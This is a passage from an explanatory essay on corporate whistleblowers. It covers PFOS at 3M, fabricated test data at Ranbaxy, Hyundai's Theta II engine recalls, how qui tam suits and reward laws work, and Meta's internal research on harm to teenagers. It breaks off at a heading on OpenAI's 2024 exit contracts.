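This explains her silence in 1999 better than her silence in 2010, when anyone could read the research. Lerner suggested that Hansen might not have wanted to know, and Hansen agreed: "It almost would have been too much to bear at the time." Her salary helped support a family of five, and her father had spent his career at the company.

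Johnson told Lerner that he had found PFOS in the general public's blood in the late 1970s and in rat livers soon afterwards, and had tried to persuade several executives to stop making it. He called himself a "loyal soldier" and said that he hadn't wanted to be fired. By 1997, he said, "It was time", so he hired the outside laboratory knowing that it would test blood-bank samples, and left Hansen to document what it found. His 1991 report supports his claim that he already knew how to look for PFOS. He never told Hansen his motive, and the only evidence for it is his own account, given 26 years later.

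## Ranbaxy and Hyundai: when the law pays the whistleblower

Jim Johnson said he stayed quiet at 3M because he didn't want to be fired. Laws against retaliation could at best have given him back the job he already had. Some American laws also give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers with their help. Dinesh Thakur received about $48.6 million for exposing fabricated test data at the drug maker Ranbaxy, and Kim Gwang-ho received $24.3 million for reporting an engine defect at Hyundai.

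### The missing data at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker, sold generic copies of brand-name medicines around the world. In August 2004 its new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that the World Health Organization (WHO) had inspected Vimta, a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients, which should have varied. Another executive told Kumar that the problem went far beyond Vimta, so Kumar asked Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to check every drug in every market. The fullest account of what followed is Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013), a *Fortune* investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with former employees.

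A generic drug maker doesn't have to repeat the brand-name company's large clinical trials. It has to show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning it puts the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same speed, and that it stays stable until its expiry date. The generic maker runs these tests or pays someone else to, and the FDA relies on the data it submits.

Thakur's staff compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the data it held. Of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, the company had fully and accurately tested eight. Scientists said managers had told them to use cheaper ingredients and to substitute the brand-name drug for Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests. The substitution guaranteed that the generic would pass, because the tests compared the brand-name drug with itself. For some American applications, Ranbaxy tested small research batches and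 presented them as the much larger batches the FDA required.

Kathy Spreen, a physician in Ranbaxy's US office, had noticed the same problem. The blood-level curves for two of the company's drugs exactly matched those of the brand-name versions, although even two batches from one factory differ slightly. She asked her colleagues in India for the underlying data, never got it, and resigned in June 2005.

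In late 2004 Kumar showed 24 slides to five members of a board committee, including the chairman and the chief executive, Brian Tempest. The company secretary had to leave the room first, according to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). The slides described fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators everything. The directors said nothing, and he resigned within two days. Under Richard De George's conditions, an employee should take concerns as far as the board before going public, and Kumar had reached the board in a few months. Ranbaxy withdrew the seven Vimta-tested AIDS drugs from the WHO's approved list, but disclosed nothing about the rest.

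Without Kumar, Thakur had nobody to protect him. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and in April 2005 the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. Thakur resigned, and he says that computer records showed the IT department had planted the evidence.

### Eight years from tip to plea

That August, Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name, posing as a scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. Nobody answered, probably because the letter contained little detail. He then wrote to the FDA commissioner, and an agency official arranged a telephone call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children.

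The agency did believe him. Its inspectors had found nothing wrong at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory in December 2004, but they returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information. Ranbaxy had almost three months' notice, and Thakur warned that senior managers were at the factory creating documents to show the inspectors. Even so, the inspectors found that staff routinely discarded raw data. The stability-testing chambers held drug samples with no record of what they were or when they had been put in. Samples of an acne drug, Sotret, broke down long before their expiry date.

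These two visits are close to a before-and-after test of what an insider can add. Thakur had told the inspectors where to look before the second visit, although the Vimta scandal had also made regulators suspicious by then.

The FDA stopped considering new drugs from the factory, but it approved drugs made elsewhere and left existing ones on sale. In February 2007 federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters. A month later Thakur, who still had no lawyer, heard about an organisation that found lawyers for whistleblowers. He filed a secret lawsuit later that year. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first contacted it, but it did not recall the same drugs from American pharmacies. The agency told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

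On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and lying to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). In American law, a drug is "adulterated" if it wasn't made to the required standards, even if the pill would work. The plea therefore doesn't establish how many patients Ranbaxy harmed, and nobody is likely to find out. The plea also covered much less than Kumar's slides did. Prosecutors charged no executives, and Malvinder Singh, who had succeeded Tempest, denied any impropriety.

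Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. In November 2011 the FDA had allowed it to sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made at an American factory that was not under investigation. Those sales brought in $600 million in six months.

### How a qui tam suit works

Thakur's lawsuit was a qui tam suit, which a private person brings on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with fraud by Civil War suppliers, allows such suits against anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. By the 1980s few people used it. In 1986 Congress raised the rewards, and *Senate Report 99-345* (1986) argued that the government could not reduce widespread fraud without help from citizens.

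A suit goes through these steps:

1. The whistleblower files a complaint under seal, so the public and the company can't see it, and gives the government her evidence.
2. The government has 60 days to investigate, and a judge can extend this for good cause.
3. The government decides whether to join. If it does, it takes charge of the case. If it doesn't, she can continue alone.
4. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
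5. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government joined, and 25 to 30 per cent if it didn't.

Suppose Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid $10 million for a drug it would have refused had it known the test data were false. The company could owe $30 million before penalties. If the government had joined the whistleblower's lawsuit, the whistleblower would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million of that.

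Most cases settle for less than the maximum. Of Ranbaxy's $500 million, $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and $350 million settled the civil claims. RTTNews reported that about $231.8 million of the civil money went to the federal government and the rest to the states. Thakur's $48.6 million came out of the federal part and was about 21 per cent of it, and just under a tenth of Ranbaxy's total payment.

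The seal gives investigators time to gather evidence before the company knows who has accused it and of what. It also keeps the accusation from people using the product. Thakur's complaint stayed under seal for about six years. A Justice Department court filing revealed the outline of the fraud in 2008, but patients could not read his account until the day of the plea.

The act applied to Ranbaxy because federal health programmes bought its drugs, and it measures fraud by what the government paid. The settlement covered claims on those programmes from April 2003 to September 2010, according to Business Standard. The invented data for Brazil cost the United States nothing, so they could not support a claim under the act, however dangerous the drugs were. Someone who revealed that a cigarette or a stain repellent was poisonous would usually have no case either, since private customers buy nearly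 all such products.

Health care therefore dominates the results. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.7 billion of that record total to health care. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits that year, also a record, and qui tam suits, including those filed in earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the total. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total counts judgments still on appeal, including one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, from which the government has collected nothing. Payments to whistleblowers fell that year, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

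The government can end a whistleblower's suit even when it is the customer. In September 2020 Brook Jackson began work at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then told the FDA. Ventavia fired her the day she told the FDA, about two weeks after she had started. She filed a qui tam suit, and the government at first declined to join. It later joined to have the case dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with discovery. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, an opinion by Judge Willett.

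Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The False Claims Act protects employees who try to stop false claims, but the trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she was doing this or that Ventavia knew it. The Act may not protect an employee who warns only that a trial is badly run.

### Kim Gwang-ho and the Theta II engine

A qui tam suit is rarely much use against a carmaker, because private drivers rather than the government buy most cars. In December 2015 Congress created a separate reward for whistleblowers in the auto industry through the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai in South Korea for about 25 years, was the first to receive it.

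Hyundai and its affiliate Kia used the Theta II engine in many of their cars. In September 2015 Hyundai recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States because machining had left metal debris in some engines. The debris could block oil from reaching the bearings and make the engine seize while the car was moving. Some engines also caught fire. Hyundai limited the recall to engines made before April 2012 and said it had since solved the problem. Kia recalled no cars, saying its engines came from a different assembly line, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Whistleblower paid $24 million for reporting Kia and Hyundai moved too slowly*.

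Kim had seen an internal report, written for management by Hyundai's quality strategy team, that cast doubt on this. He concluded from it that the company was not doing enough about a fault that could cause crashes. Kim has said that he first raised his concerns inside Hyundai and got nowhere. In 2016 he flew to Washington and took the report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as Posky (2021) describes in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*. He also went to South Korea's transport ministry and to Korean journalists, with allegations about this and other defects.

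Hyundai fired him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets, and filed a criminal complaint. American law would probably have done little to help him, because he was dismissed in Korea. South Korea has its own whistleblower law, and in 2017 its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission told Hyundai to reinstate him. The company did so, he left soon afterwards, and Hyundai dropped the complaint.

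In the spring of 2017, about 18 months after the first recall, Hyundai and Kia recalled another 1.2 million vehicles in the United States, including models they had said were unaffected. NHTSA then opened a formal investigation into whether the companies had acted too slowly. In May the Korean ministry ordered them to recall about 240,000 vehicles over defects that Kim had reported.

The order in Korea is good evidence of his influence, because the companies had refused to recall those vehicles voluntarily. His part in the American recall is less certain. Engines were failing on the road and drivers were complaining, so Hyundai might have had to widen the recall without him. His report mattered more to the question of delay, because drivers could tell NHTSA that an engine had seized, but not what Hyundai's managers had read about it or when.

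### From $210 million to $24.3 million

In November 2020 Hyundai and Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million. NHTSA had concluded that they were late in recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. Kia denied the allegations but said it wanted to avoid a long legal fight.

Of the $210 million, the companies paid $81 million in cash and promised to spend $56 million on safety improvements. The other $73 million was deferred, and would fall due only if they broke the agreement. The act allows an award of 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Kim could therefore receive between $8.1 million and $24.3 million, and in November 2021 NHTSA gave him the maximum.

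Kim could not have sued Hyundai himself, the way Thakur sued Ranbaxy. Under the vehicle-safety programme, NHTSA brings the case, and the law provides only that it "may" pay an award. But a whistleblower can qualify even if the government bought none of the cars. The programme is open to contractors and current or former employees of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships who give the agency original information about a defect or violation likely to cause a serious risk of death or injury.

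Few people have benefited from it. Congress gave the Department of Transportation 18 months to write detailed rules, and the department took nine years, finishing in December 2024. In March 2026 NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* still listed Kim's award as the only one.

The size of a reward also depends on the penalty. The Toxic Substances Control Act offers whistleblowers no reward. 3M paid at most $249,000 in penalties for its 34 late fluorochemical studies, so even with a 30 per cent reward, a chemist who had revealed them would have received less than $75,000. That is little compensation for risking a career, so a reward programme for chemicals would need much larger penalties to work.

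### The argument over rewards

Critics worry that money attracts the wrong people. In a brief supporting the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary's appeal in *U.S. ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products LP*, the American Tort Reform Association argued that whistleblowers who sue for profit naturally seek the largest fine a court will allow. A public prosecutor might decide that a smaller penalty is fair, but a whistleblower who stands to receive a 30 per cent share has no reason to do so.

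Defenders reply that a whistleblower gets nothing unless the government recovers money, so a false accusation is unlikely to earn anything. A person convicted for her part in the fraud also gets nothing. Evidence from a paid source can be genuine, as Merrell Williams's tobacco documents were. But payment makes a witness easier to attack, because a company's lawyer can tell the jury that she stands to make millions if they believe her. Documents therefore become more important. The critics' case is strongest when the government has looked at the evidence and declined to join the lawsuit, because then only the whistleblower and the judge decide how far to pursue the company.

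Neither whistleblower appears to have come forward for the money. Thakur contacted the FDA almost two years before he knew that the law might pay him. "Up until that point," he told Eban, "I had no idea what a whistleblower was." The prospect of a reward can't explain why he spoke, but it may help explain how he found a lawyer, since lawyers often take these cases for a share of the award. Kim's motives are harder to judge, because the vehicle-safety reward already existed when he flew to Washington.

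A more serious worry is that rewards could encourage employees to delay. Under the False Claims Act, damages grow with every payment the government makes, so an employee who notices a fraud in its first month might earn more by waiting. The act discourages this by paying only the first person to sue over a particular fraud, so anyone who waits risks losing the whole award to a colleague. This works best where many people know about the fraud, as they did at Ranbaxy, because an employee who believes she alone knows has less reason to hurry.

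A related problem is that the vehicle-safety law may pay nothing for the earliest warnings. *Senate Report 114-13* explains that Congress wanted employees to report defects as early as possible. But Hyundai and Kia paid penalties because they had acted late and misinformed NHTSA. If an engineer warns NHTSA early enough for a prompt recall, there may be no violation to punish, and so no penalty from which to pay her, even though she has saved more lives than someone who speaks up years later. Paying a fixed sum for information that leads to a recall would fix this, but the government would have to fund it from something other than penalties.

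Companies also object that rewards encourage employees to skip internal reports, so managers don't hear about problems while they are still small. The False Claims Act doesn't require an internal report. The vehicle-safety law usually does if the company has a system that protects employees from retaliation, but it makes exceptions for employees who reasonably expect retaliation or reasonably believe the company already knows. This seems a sensible compromise. Hyundai's management had its own team's report and Ranbaxy's directors had seen a 24-slide presentation, so neither company would have learned anything new from another internal report.

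Statistical studies can test some of these objections better than two cases can. The Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme for reporting violations of securities law is larger than NHTSA's and has paid far more people.

### The challenge to qui tam suits

Companies have asked the courts to abolish qui tam suits. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must "take care" that the laws are carried out. Critics argue that suing on the government's behalf is an executive power, and that Congress can't give it to a private person whom the executive branch neither appointed nor fully controls. Justice Clarence Thomas made this argument in a 2023 dissent, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the court should consider it in a suitable case.

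In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first judge to accept a version of the argument after that dissent. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. Mizelle dismissed the suit because she considered Zafirov an officer of the United States, and the president, a court or a department head would have had to appoint her.

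An appeals court unanimously overturned that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that a whistleblower isn't an officer, because an officer must hold a continuing position. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that her role ends with the case, she is paid once and only if she wins, and nobody can take over from her. But the court did not decide whether the suits take too much power away from the president, and sent that question back to Mizelle.

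Other courts may answer the question first. A different appeals court heard the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary's challenge in March 2026, then appointed a mediator, and had not ruled by October. Two judges on a third appeals court have urged their colleagues to reconsider an old decision upholding qui tam suits. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that the issue will reach the Supreme Court. The Justice Department still defends the suits.

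If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still sue companies for fraud, and Congress could still pay people for information. NHTSA's awards would probably survive, because the agency brings those cases itself. But whistleblowers would lose the right to pursue a case on their own when the government declines to act.

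## Meta: internal research on harm to young users

The government doesn't pay for Instagram, so an employee who thinks the app harms children has no fraud against taxpayers to report. No federal whistleblower law covers the safety of social media either. Insiders at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, still disclosed internal research on young users in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The first of them, Frances Haugen, took the research to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that protects investors.

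### The Instagram slides

Haugen joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents on her screen. Researchers had posted most of them on the company's internal network, where thousands of colleagues could read them. Haugen gave the documents to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September. With help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, she also sent them to Congress and filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On October 5 she testified before a Senate subcommittee.

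The documents that caused the most anger described how teenage girls felt about Instagram. In 2019 the company's researchers held interviews and focus groups with 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain, and surveyed about 2,500 more. They concluded that "teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression". Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of the British teenagers and 6 per cent of the Americans said the thoughts had started on Instagram.

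A larger survey that year covered about 22,000 users in six countries. For each of 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and body image, researchers asked people who had recently had the problem whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The researchers summarized one result in a slide headline: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misread the research, because the one-in-three figure covered only teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Of that group, about 32 per cent said Instagram made the feeling worse, 22 per cent said it made it better, and the rest saw no effect. On the other 11 problems, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The company calculated that only about 1 per cent of the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they traced to Instagram. It added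 that some of the findings came from just 40 people, and that none of this research could show cause and effect.

Facebook was right about the denominator, although its own researchers had written the misleading headline. It was also right about causation, because a girl who feels bad about her body may blame whatever she was looking at. Its complaint about 40 people is weaker, since it applies to the interviews, not the surveys. One per cent of the app's many millions of teenage users is also a large number of people.

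The slides were better evidence of what the company knew than of what Instagram does to girls. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that research showed social apps could have mental health benefits. In August two senators asked Facebook what its own research had found about children's mental health, and Facebook sent a six-page reply that left out these results. Two weeks after the *Journal*'s first story, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Forty-four attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan, so Haugen's disclosure probably forced a decision in an existing dispute.

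### Why she went to the securities regulator

Users were the people at risk, but the laws that best protect an employee in Haugen's position are about shareholders. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds, or breaches of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added stronger remedies and set up the SEC's reward programme, which pays the same 10 to 30 per cent share as the vehicle-safety law.

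| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the employee must tell | A supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress | The SEC |
| Time to act after retaliation | 180 days | Usually six years |
| Where the case starts | The Department of Labor, with a move to federal court possible after 180 days | Federal court |
| Back pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost |

The first row of the table was in dispute until 2018. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, said it had fired him for telling senior managers about possible securities violations. He had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In Digital Realty v. Somers, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because he hadn't told the SEC. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote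 that the courts had to apply that definition.

The ruling gives employees a reason not to report internally first, although Richard De George's conditions require them to try every internal channel before going public, and companies say they want to hear first. An employee who has not gone to the SEC is protected only by Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a short deadline. To get the stronger protection, she has to tell the SEC before the company punishes her, so a careful lawyer may well advise her to do so at once.

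Both laws use a violation standard, so Haugen needed a violation. Her complaints set the company's public statements beside its internal research and argued that the difference had misled investors. To prove securities fraud, the government must show roughly that:

1. the company made a false statement, or a true one that misled people because of what it left out;
2. a reasonable investor would have considered the matter important;
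3. the company knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
4. the statement was connected with the buying or selling of securities.

Harm to users can matter to investors because it may lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost advertising. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of a state pension fund, alleging that Haugen's revelations had reduced the company's value by more than $100 billion. This argument can be stretched to treat almost any corporate scandal as securities fraud, and critics mock it for that.

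It was not easy to show that Meta had misled investors about Instagram, because Zuckerberg had said only that social apps *can* have benefits, and his company's surveys supported that claim. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but it has no power to make an app safer, and the company's current shareholders bear the cost of any fine. In the years after Haugen filed her complaints, the SEC announced no enforcement action against Meta over them.

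Filing with the SEC still helped Haugen, because a company may not stop employees from contacting the agency, whatever their contracts say. The law also gives good protection to people who speak to Congress, and a Facebook executive promised senators that the company would not retaliate against her for doing so. Neither protection covers giving documents to a newspaper, which was what drew public attention. Facebook could have sued her over that but didn't, perhaps because suing a popular witness would have looked terrible. She also had enough savings, partly from cryptocurrency, that she didn't need another job in the industry.

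### Arturo Béjar's survey

On the day Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and three other senior executives. Béjar had led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019, after his teenage daughter and her friends received unwanted sexual advances on the app.

He thought the company was measuring the wrong thing. Its public reports gave the "prevalence" of harmful content, the share of views that were of posts that broke its rules. For bullying, this was well under one view in a thousand. But a message that breaks no rule can still frighten a 14-year-old, and someone who looks at hundreds of posts a day can have a bad experience every week even when the rate per view is tiny.

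In 2021 Béjar's colleagues surveyed about 238,000 Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13 per cent had received an unwanted sexual advance. About a quarter of users under 16 had seen hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

Béjar also wrote in his email that when Instagram asked users whether they had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, 51 per cent said yes. Only 1 per cent of those people reported it, and the company removed the content in 2 per cent of the reported cases. It therefore acted on about one bad experience in 5,000.

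Self-reports have their own problems, since teenagers may misremember the week or count as an "advance" something that an adult would not. People who have had bad experiences may also be more willing to answer. But these errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 13 per cent of young teenagers and the tiny fractions in the company's public reports. Meta replied that prevalence figures and user surveys measure different things and that it acts on both. This is true, but for years it regularly published only the prevalence figures, which were more flattering.

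Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied sympathetically, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met Béjar. Zuckerberg did not answer. Béjar's contract ended that month. He spent two years trying to change the company from outside before taking his emails and the survey to the *Journal* and, in November 2023, to the Senate. He is one of the few whistleblowers in these cases who could later prove he had sent a chief executive a written warning, which made it hard for Meta to argue that its top executives hadn't known.

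### Lawyers and virtual reality

In September 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on Meta's virtual reality headsets. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began supervising research on children so that it would not produce evidence of harm.

Their best-known example, reported by the *Washington Post*, is a 2023 interview that Sattizahn and a colleague conducted with a family in Germany. The mother said she didn't let her sons talk to strangers on their headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that strangers had approached them often, and that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. The researchers say their manager ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the claim. Meta's final report covered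 German parents' fears of grooming in general terms, but left out what the teenager said.

Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent.

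That is a reasonable explanation for deleting a recording, but it is less convincing for the written record, because a researcher could have noted, without identifying the family, that an adult had propositioned a young child. The figure of 180 studies doesn't refute the allegation either, since the employees complained that lawyers limited what researchers could ask and write down, not that all research had stopped.

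Other documents support part of their account. A presentation on research into sensitive subjects, including children, dates from November 2021, about six weeks after Haugen's testimony. It suggested involving lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would keep discussions confidential, and avoiding words such as "illegal" in reports. Every large company gives some advice of this sort. But in October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia, which was suing Meta separately, ruled that privilege did not protect certain messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. She reasoned that the advice appeared designed to reduce the company's liability. Meta said the discussions were routine and that no one had destroyed any findings. Philip Morris's lawyers had dealt with the nicotine researchers in a similar way, though they eventually closed the laboratory.

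### What the courts decided in 2026

By 2026 thousands of families, school districts and states were suing Meta, and often TikTok, Snap and YouTube as well. Two juries reached verdicts in March.

In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its apps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The jurors counted thousands of violations of state consumer law and set a penalty of $375 million. Good Morning America's *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case* (2026) reported that the state had asked for about $2 billion. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major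 lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed. Meta has so far avoided a second such verdict. The next two young people chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and in October Meta settled with two more just before and during jury selection (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). That month a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about privacy and hate speech on Facebook, not harm to children.

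The states' joint case was the largest. Twenty-nine had sued in 2023, and the trial of the first four states' claims began in Oakland, California, on August 18. Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly every state. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, gives the total as $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

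Meta may pay much less than that. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same safety measures and make a similar payout. The rest, between $12 billion and $13 billion, is certain. For comparison, Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

The changes to the apps may matter more. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the court-enforced terms will generally limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also restrict notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised.

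School districts want companies to pay for the counselling and other services their students have needed. The first district due for trial, Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, settled in May for $27 million. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube just over $2 million. In *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) criticises the YouTube agreement because the district gave up future claims over a range of Google products used in its schools. YouTube has since agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to districts nationwide if a majority accept, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). A trial against Meta, TikTok and Snap over the schools of Tucson, Arizona, is due to start in February 2027.

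The settlements did not determine whether Instagram harms teenagers, and Scientific American notes that Meta denied all wrongdoing in the states' case. The New Mexico verdict depended on what Meta knew, and the Los Angeles verdict on whether two companies had been careless towards one user. Researchers still dispute how much social media has contributed to depression among teenagers in general, and neither jury had to estimate this.

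### How much the insiders contributed

Haugen's clearest effect was on the states. Their investigation followed the *Journal*'s stories, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states announced it in November 2021, two months after the first story. Some might have investigated anyway, because attorneys general were already worried about Instagram for children. But they would have started without knowing what to ask for or that Meta had studied the problem.

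Béjar testified in the first week of the Oakland trial that Meta had consistently put profit before safety in designing its products. He could explain to jurors what the company had measured and whom he had told, as Jeffrey Wigand did for the tobacco cases. His testimony can't be assumed to have caused the settlement, because Meta also faced other pressures. Mosseri had just begun to testify, Zuckerberg was likely to follow, and Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion.

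Discovery again produced evidence that no whistleblower had disclosed. Documents unsealed in the school districts' case in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook and Instagram. Those who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to tobacco companies keeping quiet when they knew cigarettes were harmful.

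Meta says it stopped Project Mercury because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better. This is a real weakness, but every experiment of this kind has it, including one that Hunt Allcott and other economists published the same year, which found similar though small effects. Project Mercury was still closer to a test of cause and effect than anything in Haugen's documents, and the public learned of it five years late.

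Lawyers also questioned former employees under oath. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, once Instagram's head of safety and well-being, testified that when she arrived, an account could break the rules on sexual solicitation 16 times before the company suspended it. Meta says it now removes such accounts immediately. In a lawsuit, lawyers can get such testimony from people who would never have volunteered it, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't excuse a witness from answering.

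### The risk of knowing

Zuckerberg responded to Haugen's testimony in a note to his staff, writing that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is serious. Meta had hired social scientists to ask teenagers whether its product hurt them, and it received most of the blame when the answers leaked, although some of its competitors had apparently done much less research of this kind.

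A company can also benefit legally from not knowing about a problem. US privacy law requires parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but for general-audience services, the duty depends largely on whether the company actually knows the user's age. A researcher who reports that many headset users sound about ten years old gives the company that knowledge. In consumer-protection and personal-injury cases, evidence that a company knew of a danger can also increase what it has to pay.

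There is some evidence that Meta reacted as Zuckerberg predicted. Within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, it made some internal discussion groups on safety private, so fewer employees could read them. It then gave the advice on sensitive research that Sattizahn's group disclosed. If their account is right, an employee in 2025 would have found it much harder to collect the kind of documents Haugen did, and some of those documents would never have been written.

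But leaks can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had ended Project Mercury before Haugen copied anything. Leaks also do the most damage to a company whose private findings contradict its public statements. If Facebook had published its Instagram surveys in 2019 with the caveats it later offered, Haugen would have had little to reveal about them, and the *Journal* could hardly have accused it of hiding them. Plaintiffs' lawyers could still have quoted the published surveys, so publication doesn't remove the incentive not to do the research.

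A legal duty to study harm would reduce a company's incentive to avoid finding it. The FDA won't approve a drug without trials, so drug makers can't avoid bad news by declining to run them. The chemical law that applied to 3M requires a company to report what it learns about a substantial risk, so a company that runs no tests has nothing to report. American law on social media is closer to the chemical law, and in some ways weaker, because it has no general duty to report harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in 2024, requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks they pose to children and lets approved outside researchers request the platforms' data.

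The states' settlement is a small step in the same direction. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that Meta intends to share data with an independent research foundation and that an injunction prohibits the company from misleading people about its safety features. With good data, outside researchers could repeat Béjar's survey or a version of Project Mercury, and Meta's lawyers would have less control over how they wrote up the results. But the researchers would still depend on Meta to tell them what data it holds, and Meta's employees would be better able to tell whether anything was missing.

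## OpenAI in 2024: exit contracts and the Right to Warn letter

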